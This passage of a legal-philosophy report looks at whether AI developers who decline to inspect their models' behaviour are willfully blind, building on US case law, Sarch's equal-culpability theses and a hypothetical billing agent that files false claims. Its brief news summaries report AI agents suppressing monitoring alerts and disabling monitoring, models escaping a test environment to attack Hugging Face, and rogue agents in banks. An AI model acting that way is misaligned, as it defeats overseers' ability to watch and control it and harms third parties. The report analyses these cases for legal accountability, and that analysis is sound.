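# Grading AI Developers' Refusals to Inspect Model Behaviour by Their Stated Reasons

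## What it is for a developer to decline to look

Companies that build AI models usually run them too. When a hospital or a student sends a request, the developer's computers produce the answer and may keep a log of the exchange. The developer is therefore often the only party that could see how its model behaves across all its customers. Sometimes a developer has reason to suspect, for example, that its model is helping people cheat an insurer or telling them how to hurt someone, and it can then either check or decline to check.

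Since the nineteenth century, criminal courts have dealt with people who decline to check. In *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, a law professor's survey of the American cases, Simons describes a typical defendant, a courier who takes money to carry a sealed box between two people he knows to be drug dealers. If he never asks what is in it, lawyers may call him willfully blind, meaning that he suspects a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. US courts often accept this in place of knowledge, but theorists disagree about whether they should. Some think the courier is as bad as one who knew, some think it depends on why he did not look, and some would convict him of a separate and lesser wrong. Most of them wrote about American law and human beings, so applying their views to a company with a deployed model takes some care, starting with what counts as declining to look.

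In this report, inspection means any method by which a developer learns what its deployed model does. Staff can read logs. A program that flags certain kinds of content (a classifier) can scan the logs without anyone reading them. The developer can also study totals, such as claims per patient or warnings per day, or closely audit a random sample. A developer refuses to inspect when it decides not to use an available method.

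### An invented billing agent

In a hypothetical case, a developer operates an AI agent that, on its own, fills in and files 400,000 insurance claims a month for medical practices. After three complaints, the developer's staff estimate a 70% chance that the agent bills for services that nobody performed. Reading 1,000 claims would cost $20,000 and expose patients' records to the people reading them. An automated check, with no person reading the claims, would cost $60,000.

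Suppose three developers, A, B and C, face these same facts, and all three decline both checks and keep the agent running. A wants to protect the patients' privacy. B doesn't want to spend the money. C wants to avoid legal notice, which is information that triggers a legal duty or supplies the knowledge that liability requires.

A, B and C can't plead that the question was too hard to answer, because a $20,000 check of a thousand randomly chosen claims would almost certainly reveal a widespread problem, provided a reader can tell from the records whether a service took place. A thousand claims is only a quarter of one percent of a month's volume, but if 1% of the agent's claims were false, the sample would contain about ten of them on average, and the chance of it containing none would be less than 1 in 20,000. If only one claim in a thousand were false (still 400 a month), that chance would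 rise to about 37%.

Small changes to the case would make it something other than a refusal. Without the complaints, the developer would have no suspicion, and so would not be avoiding any particular fact. It might still be careless, if a decent company would have audited a billing agent anyway.

Or suppose that the developer had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and that the medical practices had downloaded them and were running the agent on their own machines. The claims would never pass through the developer's computers, so it might suspect fraud as strongly as before but have no way to check. Simons holds that a person who could not possibly have confirmed a suspicion may be reckless for going ahead but is not willfully blind. He was not discussing AI, but his point seems to apply readily to open weights. Publishing the weights was also a choice,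 though, and a developer that published them in order not to see would have less of an excuse. A developer can also try to look and fail. The Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), relayed an account of OpenAI's discovery that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A company in that position may believe it is monitoring its agents when it is not.

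Finally, a developer can look, find the false claims and do nothing. We can blame it without a theory of ignorance. Some current disputes about OpenAI are of this kind, at least as the plaintiffs describe them. After a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, a lawyer for one victim's family claimed that OpenAI had identified the suspect as a potential risk and failed to alert the authorities, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general probes OpenAI over alleged risks to minors*. OpenAI says it identified the suspect's account after learning of the shooting and then passed the information to the police, according to WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*. The two versions differ on when OpenAI knew, but in neither did it decline to look. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI for failing to report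 a school attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*.

### Grades of fault, and what turns on them

The Model Penal Code, a template for many American criminal codes, ranks states of mind by how much blame they carry. Purpose ranks highest, followed by knowledge, which means being aware that a fact is practically certain. Recklessness is third and means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Negligence ranks lowest and means failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed.

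The staff in the billing case have noticed the risk, so A, B and C are more than negligent. But their 70% suspicion is well short of the practical certainty that knowledge requires, so they are reckless if keeping the agent running was unjustifiable. Simons compares a courier who is almost sure that the package contains drugs with one who puts the chance at 20%, and finds the surer courier more culpable, other things being equal. A 70% suspicion falls between them. Willful blindness matters because it allows a court to treat some people in this middle range as if they had knowledge. It requires less certainty than knowledge does, but it also requires deliberate avoidance of the truth, which recklessness does not.

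Criminal law also counts a belief as knowledge only if it is true. The staff estimate a 30% chance that the complaints are wrong and the agent bills honestly. In that case there was no false billing to know about, however bad C's reason for not checking was.

A company has no mind of its own with which to suspect anything. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes two rules that courts use instead. One holds the company responsible for what employees do within the scope of their jobs, and the other attributes the intent of senior officers to the company. If the engineers who arrived at 70% never told an executive, the court's choice of rule could matter a good deal.

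For many offences, a prosecutor must show that the developer knew what was happening, and showing that it ran a risk is not enough. According to *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's practitioner guide to criminal liability for generative AI, most ordinary criminal statutes require the defendant to have acted knowingly, which means that they knew the facts that made the conduct criminal, though not necessarily that it was illegal. A company that bills an insurer for a blood test that was never done is not committing fraud if it made an honest mistake. When prosecutors cannot prove knowledge, they can sometimes rely on willful blindness instead, and according to Simons, federal courts have already applied that doctrine to health care fraud, among other crimes. The billing agent example therefore resembles existing cases, except that those did not involve an AI agent doing the billing.

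The prosecutor's case is harder if the medical practices commit the fraud and the developer only helps. According to Just Security's guide, aiding and abetting generally requires an intention that the crime succeed, and knowledge combined with indifference is not enough. The guide contrasts Backpage, a classified-ads site, with FedEx. Backpage staff edited prostitution ads to remove explicit wording and coached advertisers on getting past moderation. Prosecutors won guilty pleas from two officers and convictions of three more at trial. FedEx, according to its indictment, kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings from federal agencies, but it gave the pharmacies the same service as everyone else, and the Justice Department dropped the case four days into the trial. A, B and C look much more like FedEx. Proving willful blindness would establish knowledge, but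 the prosecutor would still have to prove intention. UK law is similar in that an accessory must intend to assist the crime and must know the facts that make it a crime, as Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*.

Some offences require less than knowledge. Indiana prosecutors once charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, on the theory that executives knew of the design flaw and preferred to save money. A jury acquitted the company, but the charge did not depend on certainty. Where recklessness suffices, a prosecutor has little need to prove willful blindness, because someone with a 70% suspicion is already aware of a serious risk. Krook would go further and create strict-liability offences for AI developers in cases of public harm and systemic risk, under which the developer's state of mind would be irrelevant. The refusal to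 inspect matters most legally in offences that Congress or a state legislature has defined by knowledge.

### The *Global-Tech* test

The leading American statement of the doctrine is in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a US Supreme Court case about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had agreed to supply fryers to the American company Sunbeam. In Hong Kong, it bought a fryer made by the French firm SEB, which carried no US patent markings there, and copied everything but the cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether it was free to sell the design, but didn't tell him whose design it was, and he failed to find SEB's patent. SEB later sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe that patent, and the Court held that inducement requires knowledge that the induced acts are infringements.

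There was no direct evidence that Pentalpha had known of the patent before April 1998, when it heard of a lawsuit against Sunbeam. The Court ruled against it all the same, on the ground of willful blindness, and gave a test with two elements:

1. The defendant personally believed that the fact in question was highly probable.
2. The defendant deliberately did something to keep from finding out.

The lower court had required only "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk". The Supreme Court found both parts of that test too loose because it wanted to keep willful blindness clearly above recklessness. Although this was a civil patent case, the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) called it the Court's first holding that willful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge, and said it could affect every federal criminal case that involves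 knowledge. Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, objected to this. He wrote that "[w]illful blindness is not knowledge" and that the Court had endorsed the doctrine without hearing from the criminal defence bar.

A, B and C would probably do badly on the question of belief. The test concerns what the defendant actually believed, and here the staff arrived at a figure of 70%, while most companies would leave less clear evidence of what they believed. A defence lawyer would argue that 70% is too low, because the Court attached no number to "high probability" and also described the willfully blind person as someone who almost knew.

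The requirement of deliberate action is the harder one. Pentalpha chose an unmarked fryer and kept information from its own lawyer, while A, B and C only failed to buy a check. The Court faulted the lower court's test for not requiring "active efforts" to avoid knowledge, and on that wording merely failing to act looks insufficient. But a footnote to the same passage quotes an appeals court decision, *United States v. Florez* (2004), under which ignorance is deliberate if the defendant had facts that made criminal activity particularly likely and intentionally failed to investigate them. A, B and C would very likely meet that description. Simons complains that *Global-Tech* glosses over differences among the courts, and notes that neither the Model Penal Code nor the Ninth Circuit's decision in *United States v. Heredia* (2007) requires proof of deliberate avoidance.

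So considering a $20,000 check at a meeting and turning it down is a borderline case, and probably on the wrong side if the judge follows *Florez*. The case would be clear if C's managers, after the third complaint, told staff to delete the claims or to stop opening complaints.

### A policy before the warning and a refusal after it

Many companies decide what records to keep long before anyone complains. For instance, a developer may offer zero data retention, a promise not to keep a customer's prompts and the model's responses after processing a request. Such a policy guarantees a good deal of ignorance, but when the developer adopts it, nobody there believes anything in particular about false medical bills. The *Global-Tech* test requires a belief that some fact is highly probable, so it cannot be met at that point. The formula in *Florez* likewise requires a warning before the failure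 to investigate.

The third complaint changes the developer's position, even though its policy stays the same. Last month's records may be gone, leaving the developer unable to examine them. But the agent will file another 400,000 claims next month, and the developer could arrange to examine a thousand of them. If it changes nothing, it does so despite a 70% suspicion. "We have never kept logs" then accurately describes the policy but doesn't explain why the company did not make an exception. There may be good reasons, such as a promise to patients, but the developer has to give one.

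Dates mattered in Pentalpha's case as well. The Court found that Pentalpha was willfully blind before April 1998. After that month, Pentalpha had notice of the lawsuit but sold fryers to two more American retailers, and SEB had less need to argue blindness for those sales. In *Heredia*, the defendant claimed that she first suspected drugs in her car while driving on a highway, where it was unsafe to stop and search. Simons reports that the majority purported to exclude people who decided not to check because of coercion, an emergency or the lack of a meaningful choice. A developer that receives its third complaint at midnight and leaves the agent running until morning has something like her excuse, but it loses that excuse if it still has not looked by the following quarter.

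An early and general policy can still be damning if the people who wrote it already knew what it would hide. The Backpage indictment, as Just Security summarises it, alleged that the company artificially capped the number of alerts it sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The cap did not target any particular advertisement or child, but prosecutors offered it as evidence of intent because, on their account, the managers knew what kind of business they were running. A no-logging rule would deserve similar suspicion if a developer adopted it the week after a rival's billing agent turned up in a fraud case.

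### Prosecutors and AI developers up to late 2026

Press coverage up to late November 2026 describes two criminal investigations of OpenAI by American states. It reports no charges from either, and no court or prosecutor applying willful blindness to an AI developer over its model's behaviour. Most of that coverage is American, so a ruling elsewhere may not appear in it.

Florida acted first. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a general inquiry in April 2026, with which OpenAI promised to cooperate (CBS News, *Florida launches investigation into ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, over alleged risks to minors*), and then announced a criminal investigation on 21 April. Florida law treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal, and Uthmeier said that ChatGPT had advised the Florida State gunman on weapons, ammunition, and when and where he would meet the most people. He argued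 that the chatbot would face a charge of first-degree murder if it were a person (FOX 13 Tampa Bay, *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). His theory is based on what ChatGPT told a user, not on anything OpenAI declined to check. Even proof of willful blindness would not be enough if the Florida courts require the intention that Just Security describes for accomplices.

Uthmeier has since pursued other routes. He filed a civil suit on 1 June and added to it in late September (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). On 8 September he proposed new criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The proposal may be a sign that he does not expect existing law to reach very far.

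Arizona is investigating OpenAI and other AI companies over the apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents. The investigation became public in November, in reports including Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026). Attorney General Kris Mayes declined to name the other companies or the banks, and NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents* cautioned that an investigation does not always lead to charges.

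The allegation closest to a refusal to inspect is in a civil case about models under test, not deployed ones. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over an incident in July, in which its models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to monitor the testing adequately and "ignored or missed" signs of earlier escapes, in the words of CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Ignoring a sign requires having noticed it, which points to recklessness or worse, whereas missing one is at most negligence. A court would need evidence of what OpenAI's staff believed at the time to decide which happened, and few companies will have written down a figure like 70%.

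## The view that not looking is as bad as knowing

American courts usually give a moral reason for treating willful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. They hold that a person who deliberately stays ignorant is as much to blame as one who knows, and so deserves the same conviction. The classic statement is Judge Browning's opinion in *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a drug case before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

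### Two drivers

Charles Jewell and a friend were in a bar in Tijuana when a stranger called Ray offered to sell them marijuana. They declined, and he then offered $100 to drive a car across the border into the United States. The friend thought it didn't sound right and refused. Jewell accepted. He later told a federal agent that he had thought the car probably contained something illegal, and that he had looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk. He noticed an odd empty space in the trunk but did not investigate it. Customs agents found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment there.

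The trial judge told the jury that it could convict Jewell even if he didn't know about the drugs, provided that his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid the truth. The majority upheld the conviction in an opinion by Browning. He argued that people ordinarily claim to know things they aren't absolutely certain of, so the word "knowingly" in a statute can cover awareness of a high probability. He also argued that deliberate ignorance and positive knowledge are "equally culpable", and he feared that drug traffickers would exploit any rule that made deliberate ignorance a defence.

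Anthony Kennedy, who would also dissent in *Global-Tech* 35 years later, dissented in *Jewell* with three colleagues. He wrote that when a statute requires knowledge, a court can't substitute another state of mind, even if it is equally blameworthy. He also objected that the judge had never told the jury to find that Jewell was aware of a high probability of drugs. He gave the example of a child on holiday in Mexico whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package. The child may purposely carry it home without looking inside, but he is innocent unless he is aware that it very probably contains drugs.

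By 2007 every regional federal appeals court except the D.C. Circuit had adopted the central holding of *Jewell*, according to Judge Kozinski's majority opinion in *United States v. Heredia* (2007). Carmen Heredia was driving her aunt's car when border agents found 349.2 pounds of marijuana in the trunk. She had noticed a detergent smell before setting out and didn't believe her aunt's story about spilt fabric softener. Her mother, a passenger, was visibly nervous and carrying a lot of cash despite having no job. The court had to decide whether, as some courts require, the jury must also find that Heredia stayed ignorant so that she would have a defence if charged.

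Kozinski answered no. It is enough that the defendant was aware of a high probability that drugs were present and deliberately avoided learning the truth. He reasoned that the jury instruction is meant to mark when someone has enough information to count as knowing, and that a person's reason for not checking doesn't change how much information he has. The Ninth Circuit's model instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, has the same two requirements. It excludes defendants who actually believed that there were no drugs, or who were merely negligent, careless or foolish.

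Judge Kleinfeld agreed that Heredia's conviction should stand but thought the rule far too broad. He objected that a witness who only suspected there was marijuana in the car could not testify that there was, yet a jury could now convict Heredia of knowing it. He asked whether a man who suspects his mother of carrying marijuana must search her suitcase before helping her with it. He also cited FedEx, which must know that it sometimes carries drugs but doesn't inspect packages, "to save time, or money, or offense to customers". Developers A and B have similar reasons for not inspecting their models.

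Kozinski replied that a tiny percentage of bad packages doesn't make it highly probable that any particular package is bad. But if a package leaks white powder and the carrier fails to investigate, he added, the carrier may be liable, "and properly so". The exchange applies fairly well to AI. A developer whose model answers millions of requests can be sure that some users have bad intentions without suspecting any particular one, so it is in roughly the same position as FedEx. The three complaints about the billing agent are closer to the leaking package, though a defence lawyer would point out that the staff suspect the agent in general and no particular claim.

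### The unrestricted thesis

The legal philosopher Alex Sarch gives the courts' moral claim its most careful formulation. Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, calls it the Unrestricted Equal Culpability Thesis. Take two people who each commit the act that some crime prohibits, where the crime requires knowledge of an incriminating fact. They and their actions are identical in every respect except that one knows the fact and the other is willfully ignorant of it. According to the thesis, the ignorant one is at least as culpable as the one who knows. The underlying argument runs roughly as follows:

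1. The agent seriously suspects that the incriminating fact is true.
2. The agent could find out by steps that are reasonably available.
3. The agent deliberately doesn't take them.
4. The agent goes ahead anyway.
5. Anyone who does all this shows as little regard for the people at risk as someone who goes ahead knowing.

The first three premises define willful ignorance, and together with the fourth they imply that the agent is at least reckless. Only the fifth supports the further step from recklessness to being as culpable as someone who acts knowingly. It relies on a theory of culpability that Sarch shares, on which an action is culpable to the extent that it shows insufficient regard for interests that the law properly protects.

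Sarch compares each willfully ignorant person with a twin who differs only in knowing. Under a looser test, the ignorant person would only have to be as blameworthy as *some* guilty knower. Sarch imagines a secretary whose boss bullies her into helping with a fraud she knows about, under pressure just short of what would give her a legal defence. She is guilty but not very blameworthy, so a slightly careless accountant could match her and count as knowing about a client's fraud. For an AI developer, the twin would be a company with the same product, budget and promises to customers that had confirmed the problem and carried on.

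Sarch counts the Second, Third, Fifth, Sixth, Seventh and Ninth Circuits as accepting the unrestricted thesis, at least in that they require no bad motive. He finds conflicting decisions in the First and Fourth.

### The chance that nothing is wrong

Someone who suspects that their conduct is harmful can still hope that it isn't, unlike someone who knows. If 100 people are each justifiably 70% sure that their conduct is harmful, and all of them carry on without checking, about 30 will turn out to have done no harm. Among 100 people who are practically certain, almost all will have done harm. The suspecting group has taken a smaller risk with other people's interests, so by Simons's reasoning about the two couriers it is less culpable, other things being equal.

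Prosecutors will generally charge only the 70 whose suspicions were correct. But the 30 whose suspicions were wrong made the same choice on the same evidence, so avoidance, rather than the truth of the suspicion, must be what makes the 70 as bad as people who knew. This is awkward for Kozinski's reasoning in *Heredia*, because if the amount of information is what counts, it is hard to see why the prosecution must also prove avoidance. Sarch makes a related complaint about the Model Penal Code, which equates knowledge with awareness of a high probability and doesn't mention avoidance. He thinks it would wrongly include a traveller who puts the chance of drugs in a suitcase at perhaps 60%, has no feasible way to check and makes no effort to stay ignorant. It would also miss a traveller who puts the chance at 30 or 40% and carefully avoids finding out.

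In an earlier article, *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2017), Sarch argues that avoiding the truth doesn't always make someone as blameworthy as knowing it. Patty agrees to help transport a crate for her son. She suspects that it contains something illegal, but she doesn't look, because looking would damage her relationship with him. If she were certain, she would refuse to help. It seems wrong to blame her as much as a mother who knows what is in the crate and moves it anyway. Patty is less certain, and her reason for not looking is decent enough that not looking adds little blame.

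A defender of the unrestricted thesis could say that Patty isn't willfully ignorant, because her goal is peace with her son and ignorance is only a side effect. Sarch replies that she aims at ignorance as a means to peace, and that people intend their means. A nephew who kills his uncle for the inheritance kills him on purpose, even though his goal is the money.

Sarch is wary of judging a person by whether she would have gone ahead if she had known, a simpler test that Patty's case may suggest. He borrows from Simons the example of Deborah, who drives within the speed limit on a Sunday but is so callous that she would keep driving even if she thought the risk to others much higher. Her callousness is a flaw in her character, but it doesn't make her reckless now. Patty's blame should likewise depend on what she did, so Sarch looks for the difference in her decision not to check.

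### Sarch's restricted thesis

Sarch's Restricted Equal Culpability Thesis again compares two people, but it covers a narrower kind of willful ignorance. Both commit the prohibited act of a crime that requires knowledge of an incriminating fact, and they and their actions are identical in every respect but one. The first acts with knowledge of the fact, while the second acts in willful ignorance that involves "a sufficiently culpable breach of the duty to reasonably inform oneself". The thesis holds that the second is at least as culpable as the first. Webster (2021) quotes this wording from page 110 of Sarch's book in *How to theorise about the criminal law*, a critical article on Sarch's method.

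The duty to investigate applies only to people who are planning to do something they believe would carry a substantial and unjustified risk of harm or illegality. They must take reasonable steps to find out before going ahead. Someone who suspects nothing has no such duty. Sarch's article gives the example of Laura, who has to burn down a building to stop a fire from spreading to a town and has little time to check whether anyone is inside. She has no duty to investigate because the risk she is taking is justified. Sarch also allows that the duty can arise but be outweighed where investigating would be "unduly harmful or costly" (quoted in Child, 2021, *Knowledge by any other name*).

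A person who breaches the duty and then acts has done two wrongs. Jewell chose not to look into the empty space, then drove across the border despite a serious risk that he was smuggling. Sarch argues that the two together can be as bad as smuggling knowingly. Agule explains in a *Review of Alexander Sarch's Criminally Ignorant* that Sarch asks how much disregard for others the whole course of conduct shows, rather than scoring each wrong separately and adding up the scores.

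Sarch answers this with what he calls the Principle of Lenity, which holds that an action shows only the least disregard needed to explain why a rational and otherwise well-motivated person would do it. A vandal who would gladly have committed terrorism, given the chance, is therefore culpable only as a vandal, because vandalism takes only a little disregard. Driving a suspicious car for $100 takes more. Driving it after declining to look in a compartment that the driver could open in a minute takes more still, because a minute is very little time to spend on avoiding a serious crime. If opening the compartment had meant dismantling the car, even a fairly conscientious driver might have left it shut, so leaving it shut would show much less disregard.

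The seriousness of a breach therefore depends heavily on how easy it was to check. On Agule's reading, the added blame makes not looking as bad as knowing where checking would have been easy and there was no legally recognised reason against it. The duty is less strict when checking is dangerous or difficult. Sarch also suggests that the amount of harm at stake may affect how strong a suspicion has to be before ignorance counts as willful. Some courts require active steps to avoid knowledge, which he thinks may be another way of picking out the worst cases.

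Both wrongs must also violate the same protected interests. A man who cheats on his taxes may be as bad, overall, as someone who knowingly carries drugs, but a court can't use his tax fraud as a reason to treat him as if he knew about drugs he was carrying.

### Objections

Child worries that the duty would turn a great deal of ordinary recklessness into knowledge. Many reckless people could stop and investigate at the moment they act, so failing to investigate and acting recklessly can be the same event. If the planned act is bound to be at least a crime of recklessness, continuing without checking will hardly ever be reasonable. Child asks whether an arsonist who might have burned someone must count as knowing that the building was occupied unless he "meticulously checks every room". Sarch's theory partly answers this, because only a *sufficiently* culpable breach counts, and his article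 describes the target as a particularly egregious kind of recklessness. An arsonist who searched most of the building has breached the duty less seriously than one who didn't open the door. But juries could easily disagree about which breaches are sufficiently culpable.

Agule doubts that the second wrong adds blame in the way Sarch needs. Sarch explains the added blame by saying that the willfully ignorant person has missed two opportunities to make sure of not causing harm. Agule changes the facts of *Jewell* so that the stranger's bar is in Ensenada, more than 100 kilometres from the border, and the driver has no way of finding the drugs. On the road he thinks several times that he is very likely carrying contraband, and each time he drives on. He has missed several chances to stop, and he seems worse than someone who drove for five minutes. Yet convicting him of a crime that requires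 knowledge seems wrong, because he never avoided finding anything out.

Sarch agrees that mere recklessness, with no effort to stay ignorant, shouldn't count as knowledge. But it is hard to derive that from missed opportunities, since turning the car round would have prevented the harm just as surely as searching it. Agule suspects that any good defence of the doctrine must explain what is special about ignorance itself. Sarch's reply to the philosopher Holly Smith may contain the start of such an explanation. Smith argued that a duty to investigate can't rest solely on the better actions that investigating makes possible. Keeping a weighty promise is better than keeping a trivial one, she pointed out, but nobody is obliged to make weighty promises. Sarch answered that informing oneself also has value of its own, because it shows seriousness and respect towards the people one may harm. If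 so, refusing to look is disrespectful in a way that driving on is not, though Sarch would still have to show that this disrespect is enough to make refusing to look as bad as knowing.

Another dispute is whether equal blame is also the same kind of blame. Child thinks that hiding from a hard decision about whether to break the law is morally different from making that decision knowingly. Sarch accepts a difference in kind between knowledge and purpose, since he denies that culpable ignorance can ever replace purpose. Child thinks he should accept one between recklessness and knowledge too. In Sarch's defence, the ignorant person and the knowing person both disregard the same people's interests without aiming to harm them, so the difference between them is smaller than the difference between knowledge and purpose.

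Critics who agree that not looking is as bad as knowing may still object to the law pretending that someone who didn't look knew. Agule asks why the law should not instead convict Jewell of an aggravated form of recklessness. He could find no such offence for Jewell's conduct, and if none exists, courts that rely on the pretence are convicting someone who would not be guilty under the statute's plain English meaning. Kennedy made this point in 1976. Sarch answers that where the courts' arguments for treating wilful ignorance as knowledge fall short, legislatures can write that rule into the criminal code. Agule considers this only a partial solution, because "knowledge" would still mean something in the code that it doesn't mean in ordinary English.

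The doctrine may also be more specific to American law than it looks. Webster reports Mark Dsouza's argument that in England and Wales willful ignorance is plausibly evidence from which a court may infer that the defendant actually knew. On that view, an English court could treat a developer's refusal to look as a sign that the developer already knew the answer, but it could not convict the developer of a crime requiring knowledge if it believed the developer did not know.

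### Ignorance that nobody aimed at

Sarch would also extend the doctrine to some people who never deliberately avoided learning the truth. Lawyers and accountants have incentives to let themselves stay ignorant of their clients' frauds, but Sarch (2017) argues in *Beyond Willful Ignorance* that existing law covers only conscious efforts to stay ignorant. He reasons that if equal blame justifies treating ignorance as knowledge, then sufficiently bad reckless ignorance should count as knowledge too. His Iterated Reckless Ignorance Principle would treat it as knowledge in egregious cases.

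A reckless breach is less serious than a deliberate one, so Sarch requires more breaches when they are reckless. As Child explains the principle, the person must recklessly fail at least twice to inform himself and must then act recklessly. An example would be professionals who arrange their work so that several successive checks are less likely to reveal a problem. Repetition matters because someone who repeatedly does the same wrong may show less regard for others than someone who does it once.

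Sarch was not discussing AI, but the principle might apply to an AI developer. Suppose a company means to audit its billing agent, postpones the audit each quarter because something more urgent has come up, and realises each time that it may be leaving a fraud undiscovered. Nobody there wants to stay ignorant, but after four quarters Sarch could treat the company as knowing. Child objects that omissions are hard to count. Four postponements might be four breaches or one long one, and the verdict on Sarch's principle could depend on how they are counted.

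A company can also keep itself ignorant by stopping its employees from sharing information with each other. In the last chapter of his book, Sarch argues that when employees culpably keep others in the company from learning incriminating facts, a court may attribute the missing knowledge to the company. That could matter if the engineers who arrived at 70% had orders not to tell the executives.

Sarch treats aiding and abetting as a crime of knowledge, so on his view a sufficiently culpable refusal to look could help convict a developer of aiding a customer's fraud. Such a refusal would not be enough on the stricter reading in Just Security's guide.

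### What becomes of the reasons

The unrestricted thesis gives no weight to a person's reason for not looking, whether it is generous or self-serving. Only the ignorant twin needs such a reason. Reasons for the underlying act can still reduce blame, but they do so for both twins. If the bullied secretary deserves leniency, so does a twin who is under the same pressure and only suspects the fraud.

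*Heredia* makes an exception for coercion and emergencies on the ground that a failure to check in those circumstances is not deliberate. Sarch warns against extending the exception, since almost every decision not to investigate is a response to some burden or risk, and hardly anyone would be willfully ignorant if all of them counted. Kozinski also brought motive back in to some extent, writing that the trial judge could have told the jury that Heredia did not act deliberately if safety concerns motivated her failure to investigate. Kleinfeld thought this contradicted the rule that an innocent motive is no excuse.

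Under Sarch's restricted thesis, burdens count regardless of motive. If a check would be very expensive or would seriously harm somebody, the duty reasonably demands less, whether or not the person was thinking about that burden. Suppose it really was too dangerous for Heredia to stop on the highway, but she drove on only so that she could deny everything. A jury following Kozinski's suggestion could find that she acted deliberately, because safety was not her motive. On Sarch's theory, the danger would still outweigh the duty, so she would be reckless and no worse. Equally, sincere worry about a burden that is in fact slight doesn't weaken the duty, because the worry doesn't make the check any more difficult.

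Sarch defends this partly on the ground that motives are generally irrelevant to guilt in criminal law, although he accepts that they may matter at sentencing. Webster agrees that legislatures may have good reasons to define crimes without mentioning motives, but asks why a person's culpability should follow the definition. Sentences are supposed to be proportionate to culpability, and judges do consider motives when setting them. The objection is stronger if we are deciding how much to blame a developer than if we are deciding only whether to convict one.

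## The view that the motive for not looking matters

Several theorists think motive should count before sentencing, when a court or anyone else decides whether a person's ignorance is as bad as knowledge, but they disagree about its role. Motive could be part of what makes someone willfully blind, or evidence of how the person would have behaved if they had known. A good reason for not looking could justify the ignorance, or the motive could determine how much blame the person deserves. None of these theorists was writing about AI developers, and their views give quite different results when applied to one.

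### Staying ignorant to keep a defence

The philosophers Husak and Callender (1994), in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, include motive in their definition of wilful ignorance. They point out that people hardly ever use the term outside the law. Courts invented the idea to convict people like Jewell, who may not have known, of crimes that require knowledge. They argue that the best definition is the one that serves this purpose with the fewest objectionable results.

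They settle on four conditions. The person suspects that the incriminating fact is true, and he has good reason to. He fails to use reliable, quick and ordinary means of finding out, and he wants to stay ignorant so that he can escape blame or liability if he is caught.

Husak and Callender don't require a wilfully ignorant person to think the fact highly probable. In their example, a foreigner offers two tourists $100 each to carry a suitcase home but won't tell them what is inside, and both decline. He then assures them that one of the two suitcases is empty, without saying which, and both accept. Neither tourist thinks it highly probable that he is carrying anything illegal. With three tourists and two empty suitcases, each would think his own was probably empty. They still regard the tourist who is caught with drugs as wilfully ignorant, because he had good reason to be suspicious. On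 their view, a developer's lawyer would gain little by arguing that a 70% suspicion is too weak.

The motive condition is meant to exclude people who suspect something but don't check because they are lazy, stupid or incurious. Husak and Callender regard such people as reckless at most. Wanting a defence does seem to bring someone closer to a knowing wrongdoer, since a person who prepares an excuse presumably expects to need it.

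Sarch attributes a similar rule to three federal appeals courts. In *United States v. Willis* (2002), the Eighth Circuit required the defendant to have avoided the facts "in order to have a defense against subsequent prosecution". He cites *United States v. Delreal-Ordones* (2000) for the same rule in the Tenth Circuit and *United States v. Puche* (2003) for the Eleventh. The Ninth Circuit rejected this restricted-motive rule in *Heredia*.

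Much of that split may no longer exist. All three decisions are older than *Global-Tech*, the 2011 case in which the Supreme Court listed two elements, neither of which is a motive. The Court called them "basic" requirements, which may leave room for an appeals court to add a third. But a defendant who relied on *Willis* today would need to show that the Eighth Circuit had kept its rule after 2011.

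If the rule applied, only developer C of our three could be willfully blind. Even C might not meet the court's definition, because *Willis* refers to prosecution, whereas Husak and Callender refer to blame or liability in general. A developer that declines to look because it would have to repay the insurers fits their definition better than the court's.

The obvious difficulty is that motives other than preparing a defence can be just as bad. Sarch cites *Jandro v. Ohio Edison* (1999), which concerns employers who are virtually certain that harm is coming but look the other way to keep a job going, and *Fiore v. Commissioner*, a 2013 Tax Court decision about a man who stayed blind to tax fraud in order to get and keep clients. Ignoring a danger for money doesn't seem any better than ignoring it for legal protection.

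Husak and Callender could reply that greed is a motive for the crime and not for the ignorance, since a greedy person who knows the truth can carry on and collect the same money. But this is true only of people who would find it just as easy to carry on if they knew. Knowledge can trouble someone's conscience or alarm their colleagues, and then a person who only wants the money has a reason to avoid knowing.

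### What the agent would have done

Luban (1999), in *Contrived Ignorance*, describes how criminal defence lawyers avoid learning unwelcome facts so that they can preserve deniability. They ask a client what evidence he thinks the police have and who the witnesses are, but rarely whether he did it. If he starts to confess, they interrupt and tell him to answer only their questions.

Luban calls a person a fox if he aims to do wrong and arranges his own ignorance only to prepare a defence. He places the fox at the highest level of culpability, with other willful wrongdoers. This seems right, because the fox would have done the same thing whether or not he knew.

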